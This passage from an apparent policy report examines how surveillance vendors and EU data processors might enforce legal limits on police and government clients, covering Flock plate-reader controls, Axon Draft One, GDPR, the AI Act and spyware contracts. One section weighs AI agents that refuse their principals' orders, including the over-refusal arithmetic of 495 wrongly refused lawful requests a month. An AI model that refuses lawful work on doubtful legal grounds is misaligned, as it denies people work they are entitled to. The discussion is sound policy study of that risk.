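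The settlement went further than the statute clearly required. Illinois legislators had exempted companies working for the police, but Clearview's agreement with a civil liberties group ended access for police across the state. Clearview could still sell to police in other states, however, and a ban on sales does not by itself stop an Illinois officer from asking one of those departments to run a search, as Austin's officers did.

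The Alameda suit could have a similar effect. Its plaintiffs want a court to order Flock to stop sharing California plate data with federal and out-of-state agencies. El Cajon is not a defendant, but such an order would prevent its police from sharing data through Flock even if the city later won its own case against the attorney general. If Flock agreed to these terms in a settlement, the company and a group of drivers would in practice have decided what "public agency" means before California judges had ruled on it. A settlement could avoid this by requiring Flock to follow the final ruling in the El Cajon case.

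### Whether liability makes vendors look or look away

The argument for liability is that it makes enforcing local restrictions cheaper for vendors than ignoring breaches. A filter that blocks searches marked "ICE" costs little compared with a $2.5 million claim from residents of one city.

Flock's record is only modest evidence that liability changes a vendor's behavior. California's $2,500 minimum was in the 2015 law, yet Flock left National Lookup available to California police until 2025. It shut the tool off while journalists were publishing the illegal searches, before Gibbs Mura sued and before *Bartholomew* revived the right to sue. Bad publicity therefore seems to have influenced Flock more than the statute had in nearly a decade. In August 2026, with the class actions under way, Flock began to require multi-factor authentication (more than a password at login) and announced its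 mandatory audit tool. The lawsuits may have contributed, but cities were also canceling contracts, and the timing doesn't show how much each mattered.

Liability can also discourage a vendor from checking whether its client is breaking the law. California's law covers a person who "knowingly" caused harm, and a claim for aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge. A company that reads its audit logs every month and leaves an illegal search running gives a plaintiff the evidence needed to prove that it knew. The knowledge clause in Berkeley's draft contract gives vendors the same reason not to check.

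A vendor that never read its logs can't always claim ignorance. The plate reader law requires an operator to record the purpose of every search, so Flock cannot avoid holding the evidence. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court treated a company as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A California court might apply similar reasoning to a vendor that refused to read its logs after reporters had found "ICE" in them. Residents and councils can also send the vendor a letter that quotes the rule and lists the suspect searches, and Flock could then hardly deny knowing about them.

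Once a vendor knows, liability may lead it to block too much. A city can claim no more than the contract's cap, perhaps $80,000, if the vendor wrongly blocks a lawful search, while residents may claim millions if it wrongly allows an illegal one and others like it. A cautious vendor would therefore block every search labeled "HSI," including lawful drug investigations. But blocking too much also risks losing the client, and police are likely to complain much sooner than residents, who usually don't know that anyone has searched for them.

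A better rule would make vendors liable for failing to check, whether or not they knew about a particular breach. California could do this by extending its damages section to operators who should have known about a breach, and by protecting vendors that made reasonable checks and promptly reported what they found. A vendor could then reduce its risk by checking the logs, without having to block every doubtful search. It would still need software that could recognize forbidden searches without an employee reading every entry.

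## Limits built into the product

A vendor need not read every log entry if its software refuses forbidden searches automatically. To build such a limit, an engineer turns the legal rule into a test that the software can run on each search:

| Legal rule | Control | What the software checks | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing outside the state | Block on outside accounts | Who owns the account and where the camera is | A local officer runs the search as a favor |
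| Only approved agencies may search | Approved-agency list | Whether the agency is on the list | A broader setting overrides the list |
| Delete data after a set time | Automatic deletion | The age of the record | Someone searches early or saves a copy |
| No immigration searches | Keyword filter | Words in the stated reason | The officer types other words |
| Searches only for real cases | Required case number | The number entered | The officer enters another case's number |

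Account blocks, approved-agency lists and automatic deletion remove a capability whatever reason the officer gives, while keyword filters and case numbers depend on what the officer types. Flock has tried all five since 2024, mostly under pressure from states, cities and the press.

### Illinois finds federal users in the system

A 2023 Illinois law bars operators of license plate readers from sharing data to enforce immigration or abortion laws. It also requires every out-of-state agency to declare in writing that it will not use the data for those purposes, as Adams explains in *Hundreds of police departments use camera company accused of breaking state law* (2025). Flock turned the declaration into an on-screen attestation, which many agencies ignored. In June, Flock Safety (2025) said it had cut off 47 agencies' access to Illinois data since May. All 47 had affirmed that they would comply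 and then run multiple searches for barred reasons. Flock could find only agencies whose officers had typed those reasons, so the true number is probably higher.

Flock added its keyword filter for Illinois cameras on June 12. In August, Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias announced that an audit of 12 local agencies had found that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had access to Illinois data. His office said that Flock lacked proper safeguards and had been running a pilot program with CBP "which Flock leadership was unaware of," according to the Wednesday Journal (2025). Leadership's lack of awareness is a poor excuse, since somebody at the company must have set up the accounts.

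Langley (2025), in *Ensuring Local Compliance*, confirmed the pilot and a similar one with Homeland Security Investigations. He admitted that Flock had not created "distinct permissions" for federal users, so a police chief could not exclude federal agents as a group. Miller (2025), in *Giannoulias*, quotes a 404 Media finding that CBP ran at least 118 searches in one month of 2025, each across at least 6,315 networks. A keyword filter would have stopped such a search only if the agent had typed a forbidden word.

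Giannoulias called the sharing a clear violation of state law. Flock disagreed with his legal conclusion, and the law sets no specific penalty. As Adams describes the law, whether sharing is legal depends on its purpose, and the Associated Press noted that Giannoulias had not said CBP was looking for immigrants. Flock still paused all its federal pilots and shut federal users out of its lookup features. This also blocks lawful drug investigations, but that seems acceptable because a federal agent with a drug case can still explain the case to an Illinois police department and ask for help.

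Flock's competitors have had the same problem. Giannoulias's office soon found that police in Forest Park had given CBP access to their data through a Motorola Solutions system, Citizen Newspaper Group reported. Motorola helped shut off the access at the state's direction. Other departments did not know what they had agreed to share. Mount Prospect's police chief said he had not known that his department had opted into the lookup feature, according to Axios' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection accesses Illinois license plate data* (2025). The Texas sheriff's office had searched the department's cameras for the woman who had taken abortion pills.

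### California and Virginia cut their connections

In February 2026, Flock Safety emailed California police a list of its changes. It had disabled National Lookup for California agencies in March 2025 and blocked new links with out-of-state agencies in June. It added the keyword filter in July and a required menu of offense types in December. Flock conceded in the email that data had left the state before these changes.

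If the March date is right, Flock disabled National Lookup in California two months before journalists first reported immigration searches. 404 Media's *Flock Removes States From National Lookup Tool* says Flock removed California, Illinois and Virginia after the outlet's reporting. Flock may have made the changes state by state.

After a new Virginia law took effect in July 2025, Flock Safety revoked all out-of-state sharing there and blocked federal agencies from requesting links with Virginia police. Flock was therefore technically able to cut El Cajon's old links too, but it left that choice to the client.

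Thomas (2025) writes in *Policy Pulse*, a post on Flock's website, that federal agencies "cannot reach into Virginia or California data." The block applies to the agencies' own accounts, but a local officer can still run a search on a federal agent's behalf, as the Riverside County log showed. An agent who loses direct access has more reason to ask a local officer for a search. Lisa Femia, an attorney at EFF, told Mountain View Voice that this "side door sharing" is a reason for cities to keep their list of partner agencies short.

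A city can also block all outside searches, though it and other departments then lose each other's help. Columbus, Ohio, ended statewide sharing in July 2026 after a police audit found up to 15,577 searches of its network that were possibly related to immigration, according to WYSU's *Ginther orders Columbus police to stop statewide sharing of Flock cameras* (2026). The order also stopped other Ohio police from searching Columbus's cameras for stolen cars.

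### Mountain View's approved list

Mountain View meant its list of approved agencies, about 75 by January 2026, to block every other agency. The statewide lookup setting bypassed the list by letting in any California agency that had turned on the same setting. The Mountain View Voice counted more than 250 unapproved agencies, which ran roughly 600,000 searches between December 2024 and December 2025.

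Each statewide search covered many cities at once, and most of the 600,000 probably found nothing in Mountain View. Nearby Palo Alto's cameras were open to nationwide searches by July 2023, but police there said that none of the searches by out-of-state or federal agencies had matched their records, San José Spotlight reported. An account named "Flock Safety Sales" also searched Palo Alto's data that month. Mountain View's residents cannot judge the searches for themselves because the police blacked out the stated reasons before releasing the records.

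The police chief, Mike Canfield, said that his department audited the system regularly but had mostly checked its own officers' searches. Flock told California agencies by email that sharing settings are "fully visible at all times to every agency." Canfield complained that nobody had told his department about them. Both could be true, since displaying a setting does little good if nobody has a reason to look at it.

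The software could enforce the consent rule in the model clause by holding any change that widens access until the council approves it. It should also keep a permanent record of who made each change, since the residents of Mountain View still do not know who at Flock turned on the nationwide search.

How well an approved list works also depends on which agencies the city approves. Mountain View's list included El Cajon, even though the state had sued that city. El Cajon's police searched Mountain View's data about 7,000 times in the period the newspaper studied. Mountain View removed El Cajon from the list after reporters asked about it. Canfield later opposed turning the city's cameras back on, according to The Record's *California city turns off Flock cameras after company shared data without authorization*.

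### Keyword filters and offense menus

When an officer's stated reason for a search suggests immigration enforcement or reproductive care, Flock's filter excludes every network where it is turned on, and the search runs on the rest. Flock turns the filter on automatically in states with clear laws, and since November 2025 administrators elsewhere have been able to turn it on themselves (Flock Safety, *Search Safeguards*, 2025).

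The filter can block searches that the law allows and let through searches that it forbids. When the Texas sheriff's office searched for the woman who had taken abortion pills, the officer's stated reason mentioned the abortion. The sheriff said the office was searching for a missing person at her family's request. If so, the filter would have kept Illinois data out of a search that the state's law may have allowed. But the officer could have got past the filter by typing "missing person" if the investigation was about her abortion.

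404 Media's *Police Told to Be ‘as Vague as Permissible’* reports that the advice to give vague reasons came from a police intelligence center near Houston. The center wanted to keep sensitive details out of public records, but officers who follow the advice also avoid the filter, even if they don't mean to.

Flock also says that the system does not store or log prohibited queries. This is a mistake if the aim is to enforce the law. Suppose an officer types "ICE," gets no results from California, and tries the same plate a minute later with "stolen vehicle." The blocked search is the best evidence that the second reason is false, but the city whose data the officer wanted would never see it. A filter should log blocked searches and report them to the agency that owns the data.

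Cleveland offers a rough before-and-after comparison. Signal Cleveland reported that nearly 2,000 immigration searches covered the city's cameras in 2025 before it began blocking immigration keywords that November, and that another 168 appeared in later data. City officials blamed the later searches on a fire department drone system linked to the plate readers. Flock said the link was gone and no images had been shared. The 168 searches show how linking another product can open a gap in a filter. The lower number may mean that outside police stopped searching for immigrants or that they stopped writing "immigration." By July 2026, Cleveland had disabled searches by outside agencies, and its council had voted to shut out the regional fusion center.

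California's offense menu fixes one weakness of the filter. Officers must now choose from a list based on the crime categories that American police use for national statistics, so they can no longer enter "hehehe". The ACLU (2026) objects that a menu shows officers which answers are acceptable, whether or not they are true. The menu doesn't prevent dishonesty, but it does make dishonesty easier to prove. An officer who typed "inv" could say that he was investigating something, but "motor vehicle theft" is a specific claim that an auditor can check against the case file.

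### The controls Flock made compulsory in 2026

Most of Flock's controls on officers were optional until August 2026. About a third of its 7,000 police clients had turned on its audit tool, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Langley (2026) announced in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* that all police clients would have to use it. Techlicious reported that the tool looks for unusual activity, such as an officer searching for one plate under several case numbers.

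The automatic lockout can stop an officer who is stalking someone from running another search, which is better than discovering the misuse in a log months later. It is much less effective when the agency itself is evading a rule, since the alert may go to the supervisor who approved the search. Sending a copy of each alert to the city attorney would help, but only if the software flagged the search.

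Nobody outside Flock knows how much the tool misses. The company cites recent arrests as evidence that the tool works, but the ACLU replies that without knowing how many officers misuse the system, no one can tell whether the tool catches 95% of them or 5%. An independent evaluator could plant test searches of known kinds in a department's records and count how many the tool flags. The test should include searches made on behalf of a forbidden agency as well as searches for officers' former romantic partners.

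Officers can skip the new case code in an emergency, but the software will flag the search for review. EFF had already pointed out in June 2025 that an officer can reuse a real case number for a forbidden search. The software could prevent much of this by connecting to the department's records system and checking that the case is open and the officer is assigned to it. It could also flag a case number used to search dozens of unrelated plates. Neither check would catch an officer who opened a genuine case as cover for a federal agent's request.

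Robert Frommer, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, wants searches to require a judge's warrant. He told Rankin and Lauer that the changes leave "police officers … deciding who and when to search." A warrant would be a stronger control than a case code because an officer cannot issue one to himself. But requiring one would slow searches for missing people and stolen cars. Most local restrictions do not require warrants, so a vendor that demanded them everywhere would be imposing its own rule.

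The new offense filter for outside agencies is optional, unlike the audit tool and the case codes. One city could use it to let another search for stolen cars and missing people while blocking immigration searches. The filter suits local laws that differ, because each city can apply its own rule to its own cameras, but it relies on the searching officer to state the offense truthfully.

The new seven-day retention period, by contrast, limits searches even if users are dishonest, because no officer can search a record once Flock deletes it. Langley reports that police make over 90% of their searches without a full plate within a week, so most investigations would lose little. But seven days is the default only for new clients. Existing clients keep their current periods, though Flock recommends that they switch. Police can also preserve data for an active case in what Flock calls "Evidence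 Mode." The ACLU warns that this could preserve a great deal of data about innocent drivers if it saves everything a search returns.

In August 2026, EFF's *Too Little, Too Late* asked what would stop Flock from reversing course. It quotes a BBC interview in which Langley recalled his earlier view of limits on data: "I don't know if I should be making these decisions." He had since come to support compulsory case numbers, but he could change his mind again. A city that relies on one of these controls should write it into the contract so that the vendor cannot quietly remove it.

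### Draft One and the missing first draft

Report-writing software raises a different problem, because a vendor can design it in a way that makes it impossible for the police to obey a rule. Axon's Draft One writes reports that officers then edit. In 2025 EFF reported that the software did not keep the original draft, so once an officer had pasted the text into the department's records system and closed the window, nobody could tell which sentences the AI had written. An Axon product manager had said that this was deliberate, so that clients would not have extra records to disclose.

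Losing the AI's first draft matters most in court. If a report says that a suspect reached for his waistband and the video doesn't show it, a defense lawyer will want to know whether the officer wrote that sentence or left in an AI error. Without the first draft, the officer can blame the software and nobody can check whether that's true.

California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, requires police departments that use AI to write reports to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the official report. The report must carry a notice that it was written with AI's help, and the officer must sign it to confirm that he has reviewed it and that the facts are correct. The department must also keep a record of who used the software and which recordings it processed.

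A police department cannot keep a draft that its vendor's software discards, so to comply it needs a version of the product that saves drafts. The vendor can make saving compulsory for every user in California. Because the software itself produces the document that the law protects, nobody has to guess an officer's purpose, as they would with a keyword filter. The control fails if an officer secretly uses another tool, for instance by pasting his notes into a general chatbot and copying the answer into his report.

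The saved drafts could also expose other breaches, but the same law limits a vendor's use of material from police, mostly to serving the department and maintaining the software. Axon therefore could not assume it was free to search the drafts for violations of local law.

### AI agents that refuse unlawful orders

An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, could use much more context than a filter. Suppose an Austin detective tells an agent to have a suspect identified. The agent could read the case file, find the council's resolution on facial recognition, and recognize that it was about to email police in Leander to request a forbidden search. It could then decline to send the email.

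*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, should be designed to refuse illegal actions even when the people they work for order them. An agent that can do computer work as well as a human expert could also commit computer crimes as well as one. Older proposals for building law into software usually assumed that programmers would translate each rule into code, which works for a deletion deadline but not for a phrase like "imminent threat." Current models can read laws in ordinary language, so the article proposes training agents to follow a broad set of existing laws and placing legal duties on the agents themselves.

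The case for law-following agents is especially strong in police departments. A chief who wants to evade an ordinance today needs the cooperation of officers, analysts and clerks, any of whom might refuse or tell the council. If obedient software did their work, the chief would need far fewer people. A law-following agent would restore some of that check. It would also be compatible, at least in principle, with an "any lawful use" clause, since it would refuse only what the law forbids.

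But the article's main examples of laws that agents should follow are core parts of constitutional and criminal law. A surveillance ordinance is usually neither, and local rules are often harder to find and interpret. An agent in El Cajon would have to decide whether "public agency" includes police in Texas, a question California's attorney general and the city are still litigating. If a model got this wrong, it could repeat the mistake in every department that used it, whereas a clerk's mistake would affect only one.

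Even an accurate model would often refuse lawful work, because most police requests are lawful. Suppose an agent receives 10,000 requests a month, of which 100 are unlawful, and that it judges both kinds correctly 95% of the time:

- It refuses 95 of the 100 unlawful requests.
- It also refuses 5% of the 9,900 lawful ones, or 495.

Only about one refusal in six would be right. Officers would soon learn to ignore the refusals or find another tool, and some of the 495 delayed cases might be urgent. The agent would do better to refuse only when the breach was clear and send doubtful requests to the city attorney. Even then, the attorney would have to answer hundreds of questions a month, so the model would need to be much more accurate than 95% to be practical.

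Officers could also mislead an agent, much as they mislead a keyword filter. An officer might ask it to crop a photograph and later to draft a friendly email to Leander, without mentioning a face search in either request. An agent with access to the whole case file is more likely to connect the two tasks, but it cannot detect a request the officer makes by phone.

A city considering such an agent should test it on the city's own rules. The test could pair forbidden requests with similar lawful ones, worded the way officers write. San Francisco's testers, for example, might tell the agent to ask Daly City for a face search, and then to ask for ordinary security video. The testers should count both the forbidden tasks the agent performs and the lawful ones it refuses. They should also include disputed cases, in which the right response is to ask the city attorney. Without good results, the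 city would be safer with a hard block wherever its rule allows one.

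## Suppliers' duties to warn and report under European law

European law already requires some suppliers to question their clients' orders, but it leaves the decision to the client. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, divides responsibility between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. When a city keeps residents' files on a cloud service, the city is usually the controller and the cloud company is its processor.

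Under Article 28, a processor may use the data only on the controller's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires something else. If the processor thinks an instruction breaks data protection law, it must tell the controller immediately, even without proof.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2020) interprets this duty narrowly, saying that a processor does not have to check whether instructions are lawful and only has to inform the controller if doubts arise. A company that never looks at what its client is doing will therefore rarely have anything to report. American liability rules can also give vendors a reason not to check.

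Lawyers have also worried about the wording. SCL's *GDPR and the Obligation to Notify Infringing Instructions* points out that the sentence "floats" at the end of a list of contract terms. It opens by referring to the item on audits, so read literally, the duty could cover only instructions about audits. Taylor Wessing applies the duty to instructions in general, which makes more sense because a client is far more likely to give an unlawful instruction about the data than about an audit.

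### What the processor may do after the warning

The GDPR does not state whether a processor must refuse an instruction it believes is unlawful. Its article on damages makes a processor liable for acting against the controller's "lawful instructions," which suggests the processor may refuse unlawful ones. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, recommends settling the point in the contract. A clause could, for example, let the processor suspend an instruction until the controller confirms, changes or withdraws it.

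The processor also has no duty under Article 28 to tell anyone except the controller. A regulator can demand information from a processor or audit it without suspecting a breach, but may never hear about a particular warning unless it asks.

A processor that decides for itself why and how to use data counts as a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. A vendor that goes beyond warning its client and searches the client's logs for breaches on its own initiative could fall into this category. A city can avoid the problem by instructing the vendor to make the checks, as the model clause for American cities does.

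The GDPR does not cover the data that police use to investigate crime. A separate EU directive from 2016 does, and each country has to write it into national law. The directive uses the same two roles as the GDPR and requires processors to act only on instructions, but it does not require them to warn about unlawful ones. Germany added that duty in its Federal Data Protection Act. In other countries, a company that hosts a police face recognition system may not have to warn the police about an unlawful instruction, even though the GDPR requires a company that hosts a city's payroll to warn the city.

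The police directive is stricter about records. Police systems must log each time someone consults or discloses data. The logs must show the justification, the date and time and, as far as possible, the person responsible. Both the police and their processor must give these logs to the data protection regulator on request, so a regulator that did not trust the police to hand them over could get them from the vendor.

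### The European Commission's use of Microsoft 365

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, under a law that closely follows the GDPR. The EDPS (2020) reported that the institutions' contract for Microsoft products let Microsoft define and change how it processed their data, and described this as "a broad right for Microsoft to act as a controller."

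The institutions signed a new contract in 2021, and the EDPS opened an investigation into the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 the same month. On March 8, 2024, the EDPS (2024) found that the Commission had not specified clearly enough which data Microsoft could collect and for what purposes. The Commission had also failed to ensure that Microsoft processed data only on its documented instructions, or to map which data went to which countries.

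One category, "service generated data," consisted of records that Microsoft's systems created while people used the software. According to the Commission's risk assessment, Microsoft did not publish an inventory of this data because it was proprietary and disclosure would be a security risk. As a result, the Commission could not fully describe data for which it was legally responsible.

The EDPS addressed every order to the Commission. From December 9, 2024, the Commission had to stop its use of Microsoft 365 from sending data to Microsoft and its subcontractors in countries that the EU had not recognized as protecting data adequately. By then it had to map its transfers, fix the contract and ensure that Microsoft followed its instructions. The EDPS also reprimanded the Commission, which risked fines if it disobeyed.

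Microsoft took part in the case but was not the target of any order. It saw the preliminary findings, read the file, replied in writing and attended a hearing. It objected that findings based on the situation in 2021 would needlessly harm its reputation. The EDPS answered that any such harm was an incidental result of breaking the law. Microsoft also proposed that the EDPS invite the Commission to renegotiate the contract, while the Commission suggested an order to audit Microsoft. The EDPS rejected both, because issuing an invitation is not one of its legal powers and an audit only establishes facts.

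The Commission and Microsoft each asked an EU court to annul the decision, according to heise online's *Microsoft 365*. They also changed the service, as the head of the EDPS describes in a letter, *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission’s use of Microsoft 365* (Wiewiórowski, 2025). The Commission specified the data and the purposes, and gave Microsoft binding instructions on where data could go. Microsoft finished its "EU Data Boundary," which keeps most data within the EU and a few neighboring countries, and promised to put more of the staff and data centers behind the service inside the EU. The two also tightened the contract's terms on when Microsoft may disclose data to governments and when it must tell the Commission about a request.

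Some data can still go to countries without adequate protection, but only in exceptional cases, for important reasons of public interest, and only to countries listed in the contract. The EDPS accepted this and closed the case on July 11, 2025, more than four years after opening it. The closure covers only the rules the EDPS had examined, according to its press release *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance* (2025). The Commission has since offered the improved terms to other EU institutions that buy Microsoft 365 under the same contract.

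### Danish schools and Google Workspace

In 2019 a father in the Danish town of Helsingør found his eight-year-old son's name and school on YouTube. A friend had borrowed the boy's school computer and posted a message (The Local, *Danish municipalities failed to protect kids data on school laptops*, 2024). The father complained to Datatilsynet, Denmark's data protection authority, which began to examine how schools used Google's Chromebook laptops and Workspace software.

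Datatilsynet first criticized Helsingør and ordered a risk assessment. In July 2022 it banned the municipality from processing personal data with the Google products, a decision summarized in the EDPB's *The Danish DPA imposes a ban on the use of Google Workspace* (2022). Datatilsynet suspended the ban that September and instead ordered Helsingør to fix the contract, map the data flows, update the risk assessment and set a timetable for correcting whatever was still unlawful. By late October it had sent the same orders to 52 other municipalities.

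The mapping showed that Google was a processor for the content of pupils' documents in Workspace. It was a controller, and used data for its own purposes, for the Chrome browser, the laptops' operating system and data about how pupils used Workspace. Google's general terms of service governed the browser and operating system, so its agreement was with each pupil and the pupil's parents, not with the municipality.

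On January 30, 2024, Datatilsynet ruled that the municipalities could share with Google the data it needed to deliver its services and keep them secure, because Danish school law lets them choose teaching tools. The law did not let them share pupils' data so that Google could improve its products, measure their performance or develop new features. Datatilsynet's *Brug af Google Chromebooks og Workspace for Education* (2024) gives two main reasons: Google also sells these products to others, so the improvements helped its general market position, and the pupils had no choice about using them.

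Datatilsynet again addressed its order to the municipalities, which had until August 1 to comply. Ignoring such an order can bring a fine or up to six months in prison. It suggested three ways to comply:

- The municipalities could stop sending the data, which would probably require Google to build a way to cut it off.
- Google could stop using the data for the forbidden purposes.
- Parliament could pass a law clear enough to allow the sharing.

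All three probably depended on someone who had not received the order. KL, the association of Danish municipalities, asked the government for a law while negotiating with Google. In June Google agreed to stop the disputed uses. Allan Frank, a lawyer and security specialist at Datatilsynet, said in DK Nyt's *KL* that the municipalities would also need a reasonable way to check that Google kept its promise. Datatilsynet later found that the municipalities had complied with the January order, according to DK Nyt's *Datatilsynet godkender Chromebook-løsning* (2024), but it was still examining Google's subcontractors.

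That part of the case ended in January 2026 with "serious criticism" of 51 municipalities, which had not ensured that Google's subcontractors outside the EU handled the data lawfully. Datatilsynet also warned them that they would probably break the law if they had not configured the software as KL specified. *Nyt om persondataret i Danmark* (Goldschmieding, 2026) reports Datatilsynet's closing remark that the municipalities could have avoided the whole affair by checking the product before they bought it. Iceland's regulator went further and fined a municipality €16,590 for its use of Google Workspace (EDPB, *Icelandic SA*).

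In both cases, regulators made the client correct its supplier, which is almost the reverse of vendor enforcement. The orders worked partly because the clients had bargaining power. The Commission negotiates for EU institutions generally, and KL spoke for more than half of Denmark's 98 municipalities. A single town would have been much less likely to change Google's terms.

The cases are also weak evidence for the duty to warn, because neither regulator's orders concerned a supplier's failure to warn. Much of the Danish dispute was about data that Google used as a controller, for its own purposes. Google had no client instruction to question there, and Article 28 would not have required it to warn the schools about its own conduct. A European city in Mountain View's position could instead argue that a vendor that opened the city's data to outsiders without permission had become a controller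 and was directly answerable to the regulator.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides responsibility differently, between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer uses the system. If the city in the invented case were in the EU, the vendor would be the provider as well as the processor, and the police would be the deployer as well as the controller.

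Since February 2, 2025, the act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent imminent threats and locate suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must allow each exception, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve each use first. The ban covers the use of these systems, not their sale, so it binds the police and does not explicitly require the vendor to switch anything off.

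The vendor's duties come from the act's rules on "high-risk" systems, which include most remote face recognition and several other police tools, such as software that evaluates the reliability of evidence. An ordinary license plate reader is probably not high-risk, because it identifies cars rather than assessing people. A provider of a high-risk system must monitor how it performs after the sale and correct, disable or withdraw it if it no longer meets the act's requirements. A deployer must follow the instructions for use, assign trained people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

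Providers must also report serious incidents to a national authority. These include deaths, serious damage, and any incident or malfunction that leads to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The provider must report once it establishes that its system probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after either the provider or the deployer learns of the incident. For police systems, the authority is usually the data protection regulator. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and then the authority.

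This gives the vendor someone to tell outside the police department, which Article 28 of the GDPR does not. But the duty covers only breaches of EU law, so a vendor would not have to report police who broke a city council's stricter rule. It is also unclear whether deliberate misuse counts as an "incident" when the software works as designed. If police run live recognition without a judge's approval and every match is correct, a vendor could argue that it has nothing to report. A regulator should reject that argument, because an accurate system can still violate people's rights.

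The act also lets police withhold evidence. Their duty to monitor systems and report incidents does not cover "sensitive operational data," meaning information whose disclosure could jeopardize criminal proceedings. Providers' duty to monitor systems after the sale has a matching exception. There are good reasons for these exceptions, since a vendor should not receive suspects' names in an open case just to improve its software. But a watchlist or case file may be the only proof that a search was unlawful, and the police are the first to judge what is sensitive.

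Most of these duties do not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as face recognition and policing, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products covered by EU safety laws. High-risk systems for public authorities that are already on the market when the rules take effect have until August 2, 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly. Providers must report incidents only for high-risk systems, so in practice that duty is delayed too.

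A vendor's employees can report more than the vendor is required to. Since August 2, 2026, EU whistleblower protections have covered people who report breaches of the AI Act. An engineer who found police using banned live recognition could report it to the authorities with legal protection against retaliation, even if the vendor preferred to say nothing.

### When a warning is enough

A duty to warn avoids most of the objections to letting vendors enforce the law. The vendor doesn't have to decide a disputed question, and officers can keep using the system while someone with authority looks into it. If Flock had written to El Cajon that its sharing with other states might be illegal, and a court later sided with the city, the city would have lost a few hours of a lawyer's time. Cutting off the sharing would have denied police a lawful tool until the case ended.

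Warnings are most useful when the client does not know about the problem. Mount Prospect's police chief had not realized that his department had opted into Flock's lookup feature, and he could have learned this from a short message. Warnings also help when senior officials would stop a breach by their subordinates if they heard about it.

These duties are much weaker when the client already knows about the forbidden use. In the hypothetical case, the controller would probably be the police department, so the vendor would be warning the people who had ordered that use. Officers might respond by hiding their purposes more carefully. The warning would still create a written record that would make it hard for a chief to claim ignorance later, but the record is of little use until someone outside the department reads it.

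The Microsoft case suggests that a client that knows about a problem may not act even when a regulator warns it. The EDPS gave EU institutions 37 recommendations in March 2020. Four years later, it found that the Commission had made no significant progress on several of the most serious problems. The Commission said it had dealt with practically all of them. The changes that satisfied the EDPS came after binding orders with a deadline. A vendor's letter carries much less weight than a regulator's recommendation, and the vendor also risks losing the contract.

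Lawmakers could strengthen the duty without letting vendors judge their clients. The vendor could send its warning to the client's data protection officer, whom EU law requires public bodies to appoint and who deals with the regulator. If the client did not answer within, say, ten days, the vendor would have to pass the warning to the regulator, which could demand the logs and decide whether the client had broken the law. The duty should apply only when the vendor has specific evidence of a breach, because cautious companies would otherwise send regulators too many reports of doubtful searches. It should also cover police data, where the 2016 directive now leaves the matter to each country.

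Until a regulator acted, the vendor would still be running a system that it believed its client was using illegally. It would have to choose between continuing and cutting the client off. Microsoft, for example, cut off some services to an Israeli military unit over surveillance of Palestinians.

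## Suspending or ending service to a government

Some vendors have cut off government clients. The best-known cases involve national police forces and intelligence agencies that used spyware, phone-unlocking tools or cloud storage, so they are only a rough guide to what would happen with a city's license plate readers. But they show how vendors learn of suspected misuse, how little vendors can sometimes check, and what clients do after losing service.

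### Paragon and Italy's intelligence agencies

Paragon Solutions, founded in Israel, makes Graphite, spyware that can infect a phone without its owner clicking on anything. The operator can then read the owner's messages, including those in encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal. Paragon sells only to governments, and its clients included Italy's foreign and domestic intelligence agencies, AISE and AISI.

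WhatsApp discovered the attacks after its security team noticed suspicious activity in October 2024, and in December it fixed the flaw that Graphite exploited. Attackers had been adding people to WhatsApp groups and sending them a PDF file, which installed the spyware when the phone generated a preview. On January 31, 2025, WhatsApp told roughly 90 people they had been targeted, seven of them in Italy. One was Francesco Cancellato, editor of the news site Fanpage, which had sent a reporter undercover into the youth wing of Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's party. Another was Luca Casarini, a founder of Mediterranea Saving Humans, which rescues migrants at sea. WhatsApp also sent Paragon a cease-and-desist letter, according to CPJ's *Italian investigative journalist Francesco Cancellato targeted with Paragon spyware* (2025).

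Paragon's contracts with the agencies forbade them to use Graphite against journalists and human rights activists. *Relazione sull'utilizzo dello spyware « Graphite » da parte dei servizi di informazione* (2025), a report by the parliamentary oversight committee Copasir, explains that the company had no way to enforce this rule from its own offices. Graphite keeps two records on the client's own servers: a database of material taken from phones, which the client can erase, and an audit register of every operation and login, which the client cannot erase. Paragon's representatives told the committee that they did not know whom their clients targeted.

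Paragon and the Italian government disagree about how the contracts ended. On February 6, *Spyware company Paragon Solutions ends contract with Italy* (Kirchgaessner and Giuffrida, 2025) reported that Paragon had first suspended Italy as a precaution, then terminated the contract after determining that Italy had broken its terms. The report relied on one unnamed source. It is hard to see how Paragon could have established a breach within a week without the agencies' logs. The government told parliament on February 12 that nobody had terminated a contract. By the committee's account, Paragon and the agencies agreed two days later to stop using Graphite on new targets while the committee investigated. That wording apparently let the agencies keep watching existing targets.

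In June Paragon said it had ended the contracts because the government and parliament declined its offer of a way to find out whether anyone had used Graphite against Cancellato. Intelligence sources quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Paragon, contract with Italy terminated over cancelled case* said instead that both sides had signed a document on April 12 ending the relationship with no further demands. Both accounts could be partly true, since Paragon might have insisted on ending the contracts and both sides might then have signed a document recording that.

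The sources confirmed that the agencies had refused to let Paragon check their system logs. They called the check "invasive, unverifiable in its scope, results and method," and said it would have exposed confidential data to a private foreign company. This objection was reasonable, because a list of an intelligence agency's targets is extremely sensitive and Paragon had a commercial interest in the result. But the refusal was acceptable only if somebody independent could check the logs instead.

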